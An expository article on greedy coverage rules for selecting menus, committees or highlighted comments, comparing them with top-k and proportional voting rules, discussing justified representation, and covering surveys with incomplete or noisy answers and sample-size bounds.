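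These percentages measure coverage of satisfied people, and they are a much weaker guide to how many people are left unsatisfied. In the fourteen-person case, the best pair satisfies everyone and the greedy pair leaves out two people. The greedy pair still reaches 86% of the best coverage, but the number it leaves out can't be expressed as a multiple of the best pair's number, which is zero.

Rankings allow a better guarantee when people get partial credit for their second or tenth choice. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021) prove in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* that the greedy rule gets at least $1-2/(k+1)$ of the best total score when each person's score depends on how highly they rank their favourite option on the menu.

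| Options on the menu | Approvals: guaranteed share of best coverage | Rankings: share of best score under the new bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 90% |

The older guarantee in the middle column also holds for rankings, so the new bound helps only from six options upwards. Part of the improvement comes from lenient scoring. If nine of 99 options are chosen at random, a person's favourite among the nine ranks 10th on average in their full ranking. Munagala and colleagues prove that the greedy rule guarantees an average of 20th place or better, which is weaker than the random menu's average. They also show that another method, the Banzhaf rule, guarantees an average of 10th place, and that no fast method can guarantee a substantially better result.

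None of this applies to approvals, where someone who accepts only their top five options gets nothing from their 20th. According to *Approximating the MaxCover Problem with Bounded Frequencies in FPT Time* (2013), fast methods can get as close as desired to the best score for rankings, but for approvals the greedy rule's guarantee of 63% of the best score is the best available.

The Banzhaf rule also requires the menu size in advance, so its menu of six may have little in common with its menu of seven. Greedy menus are nested, so each one contains all the shorter ones, and a chooser can draw a single coverage curve and stop anywhere along it. Munagala and colleagues show that nesting has a small drawback, since no method with nested menus can always match the Banzhaf rule's guarantee.

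### No menu size is always enough

With approvals, the number of options needed has no general limit. If 100 people each approve one option and no two of them agree, a 90% target takes 90 options, and no method can shorten the list. (A fixed number can be enough when satisfaction is relative, so that people only compare the menu with a rival option.)

The problem is easier when people approve many options. Lindeboom and colleagues show that if everyone approves at least $p$ of the $m$ options and $pk/m$ is greater than 1, the greedy rule gets at least $1-e^{-pk/m}$ of the best coverage. If everyone approves at least 10 of 50 options and the menu has room for 10, the guarantee rises from 65% to 86%.

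The same reasoning also limits the size of the menu. If every unsatisfied person approves at least a fifth of the options, then the average option suits at least a fifth of the unsatisfied people, and the greedy pick suits at least that many. Each pick therefore leaves at most 80% of them unsatisfied. After 11 picks, at most $0.8^{11}$, or 8.6%, remain, so 11 options always reach a 90% target, whatever the population size. A chooser can calculate this limit before running the rule by looking up the fussiest person's number of approvals. A few very fussy people can make the limit too high to be useful, though they may fit within the 10% whom the target leaves out.

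Very short approval lists also help, but with algorithms other than the greedy rule. When nobody approves more than two options, some of these find a menu that costs at most twice the minimum.

### Repairing the menu

The guarantees describe the worst case, and a chooser can usually do better on a particular menu. The easiest improvement is to delete redundant picks. Suppose the target is to satisfy all of six people, and L suits people 1 to 3, M suits 2 to 5 and R suits 4 to 6. The rule picks M first, then needs L for person 1 and R for person 6. M is now redundant, because L and R together satisfy everyone. The chooser can find such picks in one pass by removing each option in turn and leaving it out if coverage stays at or above the target.

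Deleting options can lower coverage that was above the target, so it is a pure gain only if the shorter menu satisfies the same people. Otherwise, the chooser has to decide whether a shorter menu is worth satisfying fewer people.

Replacing two options with one can shorten a menu even when no option can be deleted without missing the target. In Lackner and Skowron's example with 23 voters and a target of 19, the greedy menu is d, b and c. Removing any one of these takes coverage below 19, but replacing d and b with a gives the best menu, a and c. A program can try every two-for-one swap quickly when there are only a few dozen options.

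With a fixed menu size, the natural way to improve a greedy result is to swap one option for another and keep the swap if coverage rises. This can stop before reaching a better menu. In the same example, the greedy pair d and b satisfies 18 voters, and no single swap improves it, because reaching the better pair, a and c, requires replacing both options.

None of these repairs works on the fourteen-person example. X1, X2 and X3 each satisfy people the others don't, and replacing any two of them with a row option leaves someone out. To find R1 and R2, a program has to replace the whole menu at once.

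Another approach starts with every option on the menu and repeatedly removes the one whose loss matters least. In the two-row case, this finds the best menu if it happens to remove the X options first, and ends with the greedy menu if it removes the rows first. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy adding and greedy removal on simulated elections in which 100 voters ranked all 100 candidates. It measured each voter's dissatisfaction as the number of candidates they ranked above their favourite on the committee. In most families of elections, greedy adding produced between 4% and 27% more total dissatisfaction than the best committee. Removal was often better, even though it has weaker theoretical guarantees.

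The exception was a family in which many voters copy an earlier voter's ranking. In that family, adding options produced on average 2.4 times the minimum dissatisfaction, compared with 1.2 times for removing them. This result is relevant because blocs of like-minded people are common in problems that call for a coverage rule. The ratio may overstate the harm, because the best committee for such an electorate can leave very little dissatisfaction, so even a small absolute difference produces a large ratio. Running both methods and keeping the shorter menu takes almost no extra effort.

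### Checking against the best possible menu

A chooser can sometimes prove that a menu is the smallest possible without searching for a better one. If the $k$ most approved options have fewer than $T$ approvals in total, then no $k$ options can reach the target, even if their supporters don't overlap. In the fourteen-person case, the most popular option has eight approvals, so satisfying 12 people takes at least two options.

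The gains that remain after a run give a second limit. No menu of $k$ options can satisfy more people than the current menu does plus the sum of the $k$ largest remaining gains. Suppose five greedy picks satisfy 850 people, and the five largest remaining gains are 14, 11, 8, 7 and 5. These total 45, so no menu of five can satisfy more than 895 people. The greedy menu therefore has at least 94.9% of the best possible coverage, although the general guarantee for five options is only 67%. A target of 900 people would need at least six options.

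For a definite answer, the chooser can write the problem as an *integer program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities with whole-number unknowns. Let $x_c$ be 1 if option $c$ is on the menu and 0 if not, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the program counts person $i$ as satisfied. Then:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_c x_c\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{c\,\text{approved by}\,i} x_c\ge z_i\quad\text{for every person } i,\\
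& \sum_i z_i\ge T,\qquad x_c,\,z_i\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first condition means a person can count as satisfied only if the menu has at least one option they approve. If the options have costs, the program minimises $\sum_c w_c x_c$, where $w_c$ is the cost of option $c$.

Solvers usually begin by letting the unknowns take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the true answer. For the chair maker, the fractional solution is one A chair, one B chair and ten-twelfths of a C chair, or 2.83 chairs in total. A real menu must have a whole number of chairs, so it needs at least three, and the greedy menu of three is the smallest possible. The limit from remaining gains is too weak to prove this.

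The fractional limit can be very loose when costs differ. If the only option satisfies 100 people for $100,000 and the target is ten people, the fractional solution includes a tenth of that option, at $10,000. Chekuri and colleagues describe a standard repair, which is to try each option in turn as the most expensive one in the best menu and solve the problem again each time.

When the fractional answer doesn't settle which menu is best, solvers use *branch and bound*. They split the problem into two branches, one with a particular option on the menu and one without it, and compute a fractional limit for each. They abandon any branch that can't beat the best menu found so far. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1981), in *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions*, developed such a method for submodular problems, along with another that starts with a few of the constraints and adds more as needed. Starting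 with a greedy menu helps, because having a good menu early lets the solver abandon more branches.

The time a solver takes is hard to predict. Szufa and colleagues timed a commercial solver on a related committee rule with 100 candidates and 100 voters. Most families of elections took under half a minute on average, but one averaged about 27 minutes, and the slowest election took five hours. In most of the slowest cases, voters' rankings had little in common.

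Small problems don't need a solver. Choosing five options from 30 gives only 142,506 possible menus, and a laptop can check them all in seconds. Choosing five from 100 gives about 75 million, which efficient code can still check.

Some large problems are also easy to solve. If the options have a natural order and each person approves an unbroken stretch of it, as with seat heights or volume settings, fast methods always find the best menu. Lindeboom and colleagues credit Peters with the proof for a fixed menu size. A chair maker choosing among seat heights therefore doesn't need to settle for the greedy answer.

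## How the rule compares with top-k and proportional rules

The chair maker could also choose its designs with a rule that voting theorists have proposed for electing committees. Like the greedy coverage rule, most of these rules pick the option with the most support, adjust the count and repeat. They differ in how much of a pick's support they remove from the count before the next pick.

Suppose the maker has four production lines. As before, 50 of its 100 buyers approve A1 to A4, 30 approve B1 and B2, 12 approve only C and 8 approve only D. Several of the rules use the number of people per option, which is $n/k = 100/4 = 25$.

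| Rule | What it removes after a pick | Menu of four | Buyers satisfied | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Nothing | A1, A2, A3, A4 | 50 | 200 |
| Sequential proportional approval voting | Part of each supporter's weight | A1, B1, A2, A3 | 80 | 180 |
| Method of equal shares | The price each supporter pays | A1, A2, B1 and an empty place | 80 | 130 |
| *n/k* rule | 25 supporters | A1, B1, A2, C | 92 | 142 |
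| Greedy coverage | Every supporter | A1, B1, C, D | 100 | 100 |

The last column adds up the approvals of the chosen chairs, so a buyer who likes three of them counts three times. Greedy coverage has the most satisfied buyers and the fewest total approvals, and top-k has the reverse.

### How the proportional rules work

Sequential proportional approval voting is the standard form of Thiele's addition method. A buyer with one approved chair on the menu counts as half a buyer in the next round, a buyer with two counts as a third, and so on. Once A1 is on the menu, the other A chairs have a weight of 25 each, so B1 wins with 30. A2 is next with 25. A3 then has $50/3$, or about 16.7, just ahead of B2 with 15 and C with 12.

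This is a shortcut for *proportional approval voting* (PAV), which scores whole menus. A menu gets $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1j$ points for each person who approves $j$ of its options, and PAV chooses the menu with the most points. The shortcut finds the best menu in the chair example, with 121.7 points, but finding the best menu is NP-hard in general.

The *n/k* rule removes only 25 supporters after each pick, or all of them if there are fewer. Twenty-five A buyers remain after A1 is picked, so B1 beats the other A chairs by 30 to 25. Picking A2 then removes the remaining A buyers, which leaves C in the lead with 12. Aziz and colleagues describe this version as an adaptation of the single transferable vote. It also resembles a greedy form of Monroe's rule, under which each committee member represents roughly the same number of voters. When supporters have different second choices, the result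 can depend on which ones the rule removes. One sensible policy is to remove the people with the fewest other approved options, because those who remain are easier to satisfy later.

The method of equal shares gives everyone the same budget. Suppose each buyer has $1 and a chair costs $25. At each step, the rule buys the chair that needs the smallest contribution from each supporter, and a supporter who is short pays whatever they have left. The fifty A buyers pay 50 cents each for A1 and 50 cents each for A2, which uses up their money. The thirty B buyers pay about 83 cents each for B1 and have $5 left between them. The C buyers have $12 in total and the D buyers have $8, so no group has enough for a fourth chair.

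A separate completion rule has to fill the empty place. Choosing the remaining chair with the most approvals adds A3 and leaves coverage at 80%, while choosing the one that satisfies the most additional buyers adds C and raises coverage to 92%. *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) has a larger example with 24 voters and twelve places, in which equal shares fills nine places and satisfies 20 voters. Filling the other three places for coverage satisfies 23 voters and gives 68 approvals in total, while filling them for approvals gives 86 approvals but leaves the number of satisfied voters at 20. The completion rule can therefore matter a lot when many places are empty.

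If the goal is to satisfy 90% of people rather than to fill four production lines, greedy coverage reaches it with three chairs and the *n/k* rule with four. Sequential proportional approval voting and top-k both take seven, because they add all four A chairs and both B chairs before C. The *n/k* rule and equal shares also require a menu size as an input, so a chooser with a target has to run them at several sizes.

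### Justified representation

Top-k gives thirty B buyers nothing, although they agree on a chair and make up more than a quarter of the population. *Justified representation* rules this out. It requires a menu of $k$ options to satisfy at least one member of every group of $n/k$ or more people who share an approved option.

The requirement guarantees that fewer than $n/k$ of any option's supporters are unsatisfied, even though one satisfied member is enough for each group. For example, any 25 of the fifty A buyers form a group, so the menu can't leave 25 of them unsatisfied.

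Greedy coverage always provides justified representation. Aziz and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose that after $k$ picks, a group of at least $n/k$ people is wholly unsatisfied although its members all approve some option $c$. The members were unsatisfied in every round, so $c$ always had at least $n/k$ unsatisfied supporters. The rule picked other options instead, so each pick must have satisfied at least $n/k$ new people. Together, the $k$ picks satisfied at least $k\times n/k=n$ people, which is everyone, contradicting the assumption that the group is unsatisfied.

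The same reasoning works when the rule stops early at a target share. If $g$ unsatisfied people share an option after $j$ picks, each pick satisfied at least $g$ people, and the group itself adds another $g$. Hence

$$jg+g\le n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g\le\frac{n}{j+1}.$$

After three picks, for example, a group of unsatisfied people who all agree on an option can make up at most a quarter of the population. The greedy menu therefore provides justified representation for however many options it contains.

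High coverage also guarantees justified representation, whatever method produced the menu. If a menu of $k$ options covers more than $1-1/k$ of the population, fewer than $n/k$ people are unsatisfied, which is too few to form a group entitled to representation under the definition. For four options, the threshold is 75%. Any menu of up to nine options that reaches a 90% target therefore satisfies justified representation.

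On longer menus, a coverage target no longer guarantees representation. With 20 options chosen for 100 people, any five people who share an option are entitled to representation, but a 90% target can leave out ten people, including all five. The greedy rule prevents this because, after 20 picks, at most four unsatisfied people can share an option ($100/21$, rounded down).

Justified representation doesn't guarantee high coverage. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues point out in *The Price of Justified Representation* (2021) that it imposes no requirement when no large group agrees on an option. If 100 people each approve a different option, any menu of four options satisfies it, even if nobody approves any of the four.

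### Auditing a menu

To check a finished menu, the chooser counts the unsatisfied supporters of each option that is not on it. The menu fails if any count reaches $n/k$. The greedy rule already uses these counts to pick its next option, so the check takes almost no extra work.

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) turns this check into a score. For approval ballots, the score is the size of the largest unsatisfied group that shares an option, divided by $n/k$. A score below 1 passes, and lower is better. The top-k menu of chairs scores $30/25=1.2$, sequential proportional approval voting scores 0.48, the *n/k* rule scores 0.32 and greedy coverage scores 0.

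Researchers applied a version of the score to past deliberations run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where participants propose questions for a panel of experts and a moderator chooses a few. Computer selections generally represented participants better than the moderators' choices did. One of the methods, an integer program, looked for the best score among the participants' own questions, so a moderator choosing from the same list could at most have matched its score.

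The participants had not voted on each other's questions. De and colleagues estimated how much each person would value a question from how closely its wording matched the question that person had proposed. This method is easy to explain to participants, but someone may care more about another person's question on a different subject than about a rewording of their own.

### Which rules guarantee it

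Top-k can fail with as few as three places. It passes in the chair example with three chairs only because the 30 B buyers are fewer than the 33.3 that the definition requires in that case.

Sequential proportional approval voting always satisfies justified representation with up to five places but can fail with six or more. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 1,199 voters and ten places, where a group needs 119.9 voters to be entitled to representation. One candidate has 120 supporters who approve nobody else. After three picks, seven other candidates score 120.5 each, partly because voters who already have one winner still count for half. Picking one of the seven doesn't lower the others' scores, so they fill the remaining places and the group of 120 gets nobody. Greedy coverage would have picked that group's candidate fourth.

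Among sequential rules with fixed weights, only the one that removes satisfied people guarantees justified representation at every menu size. Aziz and colleagues prove that if a rule gives any fixed positive weight to people who have exactly one approved option on the menu, it fails justified representation for some large enough menu.

The weight can be positive if it shrinks as the population grows. With a weight of $1/n$ for a second approved option, $1/n^2$ for a third and so on, the rule still provides justified representation and makes better use of spare places. For a fifth chair line, it picks A2 instead of an arbitrary design, because A2 gives fifty buyers a second choice.

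PAV, the *n/k* rule and equal shares also always provide justified representation.

### Groups large enough for two options

Half of the buyers approve the A chairs, but greedy coverage gives them only one chair out of four, the same number as the eight buyers who approve D. *Extended* justified representation accounts for group size. If a group has at least $\ell\cdot n/k$ people who all approve the same $\ell$ options, at least one person in the group must approve at least $\ell$ options on the menu.

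The fifty A buyers are $2\times25$ people who approve the same four options, so they are entitled to two. Greedy coverage gives each of them only one approved chair on the menu, so it fails the extended requirement. The other three proportional menus in the table meet it because they contain at least two A chairs. Equal shares and exact PAV meet it in every election, while the *n/k* rule and sequential proportional approval voting sometimes fail.

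Equal shares and PAV also meet a stricter condition called EJR+, which doesn't require the group to share $\ell$ options. If all its members approve a single option that is missing from the menu, at least one of them must have at least $\ell$ approved options on the menu. Peters, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees*, describe PAV as the only known natural rule that combines EJR+ with Pareto optimality. A menu is Pareto optimal if no other menu would give someone more approved options without giving anyone fewer.

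Computing exact PAV is NP-hard, but a faster algorithm approximates it. The algorithm first finds a menu with fractional options, rounds these to whole options, and then swaps options as long as the PAV score improves by enough. The resulting menu satisfies EJR+ and has at least 79% of the best possible PAV score. An earlier algorithm has the same 79% guarantee but makes no swaps, and its menus can fail even ordinary justified representation, so a menu with a high PAV score still needs to be checked for people it leaves out.

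*Balanced* justified representation instead requires that about $n/k$ people can be assigned to each option on the menu so that no group of $n/k$ people who share an approved option are all assigned options they don't approve. Take three people and three places, where two people approve α and α′ and the third approves β and β′. The menu α, β, β′ provides ordinary justified representation, but it gives two-thirds of the people one-third of the places. It fails the balanced version because only one of α's two supporters can be assigned to it, and the other must be assigned to β or β′.

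*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) credits the idea to Fish and colleagues' work on generated statements, but its wording is stricter than the version above. It requires someone in the group to be assigned to the very option the group shares. No menu of four chairs can meet that condition, because any 25 A buyers share all four A designs, and with 25 places per design there are always 25 A buyers who were not assigned to A1. The version above avoids this problem because a buyer with A2 has no reason to complain about missing A1.

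### Variety, popularity or proportion

Greedy coverage suits cases where each person uses one option and many people can use the same one. Fifty buyers can all use chair design A1, so a limit of 25 people per design would serve no purpose, and adding A2 would help them little. Failing to give them two options matters only if they would benefit from the second.

A second option for A buyers can be useful as a backup. If A1 turns out to be faulty after launch, the greedy menu drops from 100 satisfied buyers to 50, while the *n/k* menu stays at 92 because A2 is already in production. A second option also helps if some A buyers approve of A1 but mildly dislike it, since they may find A2 far more comfortable.

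An elected council is different, because its members vote. A council of A1, B1, C and D would give the fifty supporters of A, who are half of the voters, one seat in four and no more power than the eight supporters of D. Aziz and colleagues mention films for a flight and dishes for a banquet as other cases where large groups may deserve several places. A proportional rule is also useful for summarizing a debate if readers will take the number of comments on each side as a sign of how many people hold that view. The greedy menu is better if the summary is meant to show the range of views.

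In another example from Aziz and colleagues, 98 of 100 voters approve a and b, one approves c and one approves d. With three places to fill, greedy coverage picks a, c and d, so two of the three places go to options with one supporter each. This looks absurd for a council. With a 90% target instead of a fixed number of places, the rule stops after a, which covers 98% of voters, and has no other places to fill.

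Top-k is the natural choice when approvals are evidence of quality and people benefit from every good option, as when choosing the finalists of a competition. It also requires only each option's approval total, while the other rules require data on which approvals came from the same person.

### What representation costs in approvals

Elkind and colleagues use a two-stage version of the greedy rule to combine representation with other aims. The rule makes greedy picks only while the best option adds at least $n/k$ people. It can then fill the remaining places in any way and still provide justified representation, because no remaining option has the support of $n/k$ unrepresented people.

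In the chair example this takes two picks, A1 and B1, since C would add only 12 buyers. The maker can use the other two places for C and D, which gives full coverage and 100 approvals, or for A2 and A3, which gives 80% coverage and 180 approvals. The maximum for any menu is 200 approvals, so requiring justified representation lowers the maximum number of approvals by 10%.

Requiring justified representation never lowers the best achievable coverage, because every menu with the highest possible coverage provides it. If such a menu left out a group of $n/k$ people who share an option, its $k$ options would satisfy at most $n-n/k$ people. At least one of those options would then be the only approved option for fewer than $n/k$ people. Replacing it with the group's option would raise coverage, so the menu could not have had the highest coverage.

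The loss in approvals can be much larger. Suppose a news site with 1,000 readers highlights 100 comments. One hundred readers all like the same 100 comments, and the other 900 form 90 groups of ten, each with one comment of its own. Top-k highlights the large group's 100 comments and collects 10,000 approvals, but the other 900 readers see nothing they like. Justified representation requires a comment for each small group, which leaves ten places for the large one. Every reader then sees a comment they like, but the total falls to 1,900 approvals, a drop by a factor of about 5.3.

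Elkind and colleagues prove that the worst-case factor is close to $\sqrt{k}/2$ for large menus, or about 5 for 100 options. Finding the most approved menu that provides justified representation is NP-hard, and the two-stage rule is guaranteed to come about as close to that menu as any fast method can. In their simulated elections, menus did much better than the worst case and scored well on both approvals and coverage.

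Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this loss, also in comment sections, in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. In their model, a platform highlights the set of $k$ comments with the highest total score among sets that satisfy justified representation. The score might be engagement, such as the number of likes, a computer's rating of civility, or a *bridging* score, which rewards comments that people from opposing groups both approve. One simple bridging score is a comment's approval rate in the group that likes it least.

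A high bridging score doesn't ensure that many people are satisfied. In an illustration by Revel and colleagues with six users, the three comments with the best bridging scores satisfy only two users. The other four form two pairs, and each pair agrees on a comment that the platform leaves out. Justified representation would give each pair a comment. It doesn't require knowing anyone's politics or background, because it identifies groups from the comments people approve.

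Revel and colleagues show that when opinions fall into a few clusters, the requirement barely reduces engagement or civility. They also tested it on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where participants write short opinions and vote on each other's. With the requirement, more people approved of at least one highlighted comment, and the other measures of quality did not drop noticeably.

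Requiring justified representation lowered scores only slightly, partly because the requirement was easy to meet. According to Hafid and colleagues, one or two comments in a set of eight were typically enough, so the platform could choose the other six or seven by score alone. A small reduction isn't guaranteed for every type of score. If a group agrees on only one comment and that comment ranks last for civility, the platform has to include a very low-scoring comment or leave the group out.

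### Tests on opinion data

Hafid and colleagues compared several of these rules on Remesh data about the right to protest. The data cover six questions put to samples of the American public. Each question had 105 to 307 participants and about as many written opinions. Each participant voted on only a few opinions, so Remesh estimated the probability that they would approve of each of the others. Hafid and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as approval.

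The researchers called two of the six questions controversial because five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of participants without one they approved of. On the other four questions, random choice left out fewer than 5%. The researchers measured the share of participants left out, both overall and for the median political group, and the highest approval that any selected opinion had across all groups. They also measured how similar the selected opinions were to each other and how far the most neglected opinion was from the nearest selected one.

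The comparison included top-k, a bridging rule and a diversity rule that spreads its picks across the range of opinions. It also included the two-stage greedy rule, an *n/k* rule and DiverseBJR, a new variant designed to avoid near-duplicates.

On the controversial questions, top-k satisfied no more people than random choice, and sometimes fewer. This happens when the most popular opinions all appeal to the same people, as with the four A chairs. The two-stage, *n/k* and DiverseBJR rules left out far fewer people when they selected only a few opinions, and DiverseBJR usually did best with two or three. Bridging satisfied more people than top-k but typically fewer than these three rules. The opinions the three rules selected had about as much agreement across political groups as those top-k selected, but less than those selected by bridging, which aims for such agreement.

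With more opinions, the advantage was less consistent, and the diversity rule sometimes satisfied more people than the two-stage and *n/k* rules. But these results probably understate what a full greedy coverage rule could do, because Hafid and colleagues filled the remaining places at random once no opinion would satisfy another $n/k$ people. If one or two picks reach that point, most of a longer selection is random. A full greedy rule would have kept choosing opinions that satisfied additional people.

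Hafid and colleagues repeated the tests on data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, where people in groups of five had voted on all of each other's opinions. The findings were similar across 174 groups, except that top-k did best when selecting a single opinion, which surprised them. The random filling also explains this result. With one place, $n/k$ is the whole group, so the two-stage rule picks greedily only if all five people approve the same opinion. Otherwise it picks at random. A full greedy coverage rule would have matched top-k, because both start with the most approved option.

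The UK data show that the pattern doesn't depend on Remesh's estimated votes, although five opinions are too few to need an algorithm to summarise them. The evidence from larger groups comes from only two controversial questions, both about protest. In the main tests, DiverseBJR also used a very loose definition of near-duplicates, which included any two opinions unless more than 80% of participants voted differently on them. All the tests used existing data, so they can't show whether people in a live discussion would feel better represented.

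### Greedy cover as a yardstick

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, used a greedy rule only to judge their own method for choosing which arguments voters see before a binding vote. They argued that every voter should be able to recompute the selection from public records. Their method ranks an argument by how many people have endorsed it, plus a bonus for the endorsements of arguments that it supports or rebuts.

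For comparison, Syed and colleagues ran a greedy cover on the same arguments after each poll had closed. It covered reasons instead of people, picking at each step the argument that added the most reasons not yet listed. They ruled it out for actual use because a person or program has to decide which reasons each argument contains, so a voter who disagreed with the selection would have to dispute an interpretation of the text.

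In simulations with 1,000 artificial voters, each side had 30 possible reasons and a list of 20 arguments. On average, the endorsement rule's lists contained 80.6% of all the reasons that came up by the end of the poll, and the greedy lists contained 83.7%. Most of the reasons missing from both came from arguments that nobody had written yet when the voter saw the list. Of the reasons already available, the endorsement rule's lists covered 96.8% and the greedy lists covered 100%.

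Greedy selection doesn't always find the best possible list, so its result isn't normally an upper limit. Here it is, because the greedy list covered 100% of the available reasons. The small gap between the endorsement rule and that limit is weak evidence for the rule, though, since lists drawn at random covered almost as many reasons. There were only about 50 arguments per side, so a list of 20 contained a large share of them. With five arguments per side, the endorsement rule and random choice both covered about 45% of the reasons. Syed and colleagues report no greedy result for lists of five, where careful selection would have had much more room to improve coverage.

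The rule's lists also contained 3.3 times as many endorsements as randomly chosen lists, and voters met new reasons earlier. When 70% of new arguments failed to give a proper reason for their side, the rule covered about five to seven percentage points more of the genuine reasons than random choice did. These results depend on the artificial voters, who were less likely to endorse arguments without reasons.

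Their objection to the greedy cover doesn't apply when coverage is based on people's approvals. That rule doesn't use the text of the options, and anyone with the full list of approvals can recompute every pick. But the list has to show which approvals came from the same person, even if it leaves out names. A long and unusual set of approvals could still identify someone, so letting anyone fully check the selection may conflict with keeping votes secret.

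## Working from partial, noisy or strategic answers

The chair maker knew what each of its 100 buyers thought of all eight designs. Surveys with many options rarely get such complete answers. On Polis, a platform where people comment on a public question and vote on each other's comments, a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing rules produced 197 comments. The average participant voted on fewer than 11 of them, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2023).

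Counting a missing vote as a no favours the comments that the platform showed to the most people. A popularity count can correct for this by dividing each comment's approvals by the number of people who voted on it. A coverage rule also depends on whether two comments appeal to the same people, which can be learned only from people who voted on both. If each of the discussion's 1,921 participants had voted on 10 or 11 comments at random, about five people would have voted on both comments in any given pair, and probably nobody would have voted on all three in any given set of three.

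### Fixed and adaptive questions

A fixed survey decides in advance which options to show to whom. Halpern and colleagues illustrate its weakness with an example in which only three of many options have any support. Half of the people approve only option 1, and the other half approve both 2 and 3. A menu of two has to include option 1 to satisfy everyone. But all three options have 50% approval, so the chooser can tell them apart only by asking the same people about at least two of them. The survey's designer doesn't know in advance which three options matter, so the survey has to ask about a large share of all possible pairs, of which there are 19,306 for 197 options.

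Lindeboom and colleagues prove that a fixed survey about $m$ options needs at least on the order of $m^2$ answers to come reliably close to the greedy rule's usual guarantee of 63% of the best coverage. The number of pairs of options also grows with $m^2$. For justified representation, Halpern and colleagues show that a fixed survey needs far more for some menu sizes, at least on the order of $m^{11}$ queries, each asking one person about a short list of options.

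In an adaptive survey, the chooser uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. In the example, the chooser would first look for options with any support, find three, and then ask new people about those three together. Lindeboom and colleagues show that adaptive questioning needs only about $m$ answers, apart from logarithmic factors. The number can't be much lower, because if only one option has any supporters, the chooser may have to ask about nearly every option to find it.

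Their greedy method nearly matches this minimum. In each round, it shows randomly chosen people lists of, say, 20 options. Every list contains the current menu, and the options not yet on the menu are spread across the lists. The method estimates an option's gain as the share of people who approve it but nothing already on the menu, then adds the option with the highest estimate. It can't use small samples to find an option that one person in 100,000 approves, so it works only when a short menu can satisfy a sizeable share of people.

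Lindeboom and colleagues tested the method on 18 Polis discussions and on simulated votes, with menus of eight options. When each person answered about one list of 20, coverage was 85% to 95% of what the greedy rule achieved with complete answers. They also tested an adaptive method that improves a menu by swapping options. Guaranteeing its result in the Taiwanese discussion would require each participant to answer about 700 million lists, but five lists per person were enough to reach about 95% of its coverage with complete answers, on average across the Polis data.

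These tests required complete votes, so the researchers filled in the missing Polis votes artificially. With complete votes, the better of the two coverage methods scored on average only 6.3% higher than top-k on the Polis data, so missing answers can reduce coverage by as much as a better rule increases it.

Halpern and colleagues designed an adaptive method for extended justified representation. Choosing a menu of $k$ options from $m$ takes on the order of $m\,k^6\log k\,\log m$ queries. This is manageable when there are many options, but it grows quickly with the length of the menu. On data from Polis and Reddit, the method found menus that approximately met the requirement with far fewer votes.

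Sometimes the existing answers are enough to determine the next pick. Suppose 40 buyers have accepted chair A, 25 have accepted B, and 12 haven't answered about B. Even if all 12 say yes, B reaches only 37, so the rule can pick A first without asking them. Lu and Boutilier extended this idea in a greedy method for partial rankings. For each option it could add, the method calculates the most satisfaction people could lose compared with adding a different option, considering every way their rankings could be completed. It then adds the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If that loss is zero at every step, the menu is the same one the greedy rule would choose from complete rankings.

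### Wrong answers

People also make mistakes, so in a second model Lindeboom and colleagues assume that each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong. A reliable result then takes on the order of $n\times m$ answers for $n$ people and $m$ options, so the chooser has to ask nearly everyone about nearly everything. With a 10% error rate in the Taiwanese discussion, their guarantee requires asking each question 32 times. Repetition wouldn't help with someone who misunderstands the question, because they would probably give the same wrong answer every time.

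In the tests, a 10% error rate lowered coverage by only 3% to 5% when people answered every question once. Errors lowered coverage more when some answers were also missing. Coverage was then 70% to 80% of its level with complete and accurate answers when there was one list per person, and 85% to 95% when there were five.

Mistakes also distort measured coverage, because one mistaken yes is enough to count someone as satisfied. Suppose people wrongly approve 10% of the options they dislike. Someone who dislikes all ten options on a menu then has a 65% chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) of counting as satisfied.

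### Measuring coverage on new people

A chooser who surveys a sample usually wants to know how many people the menu would satisfy in the whole population. Coverage in the sample overstates this, because the rule favours options that happened to do well with the people sampled.

Suppose a firm surveys 100 people about 100 designs, each of which suits a random 10% of the population. By chance, the most popular design in the sample will get about 18 approvals. The rule picks that design, then the most popular one among the remaining 82 people, and so on. After five picks, the menu satisfies roughly two-thirds of the sample. In the population, the same five designs satisfy only $1-0.9^5$, or 41%.

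A large enough sample makes this error small for every menu the rule might pick. For one menu chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the coverage measured on $n$ random people differs from the true coverage by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $M$ possible menus, the probability that at least one of them is off by that much is at most $M$ times as large. Statisticians call this second step the union bound. Setting the result to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

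$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For menus of five from 100 options, a simple count gives $M=100^5$. To be 95% sure that every menu is measured within 5 points, the chooser needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2\times100^5/0.05)}{2\times0.05^2}\approx 5{,}343.$$

The simple count treats each ordering of the same five options as a separate menu. Ignoring order leaves 75,287,520 menus, which lowers the requirement to 4,366 people. This is still a worst case, because the bound adds up the risk of error for each menu as if the errors occurred separately, even though menus that share four options usually have similar coverage.

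In this formula, the sample size doesn't depend on the population size, and doubling the number of options adds only about 700 people. Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) shows that the hardest cases require samples that grow this way.

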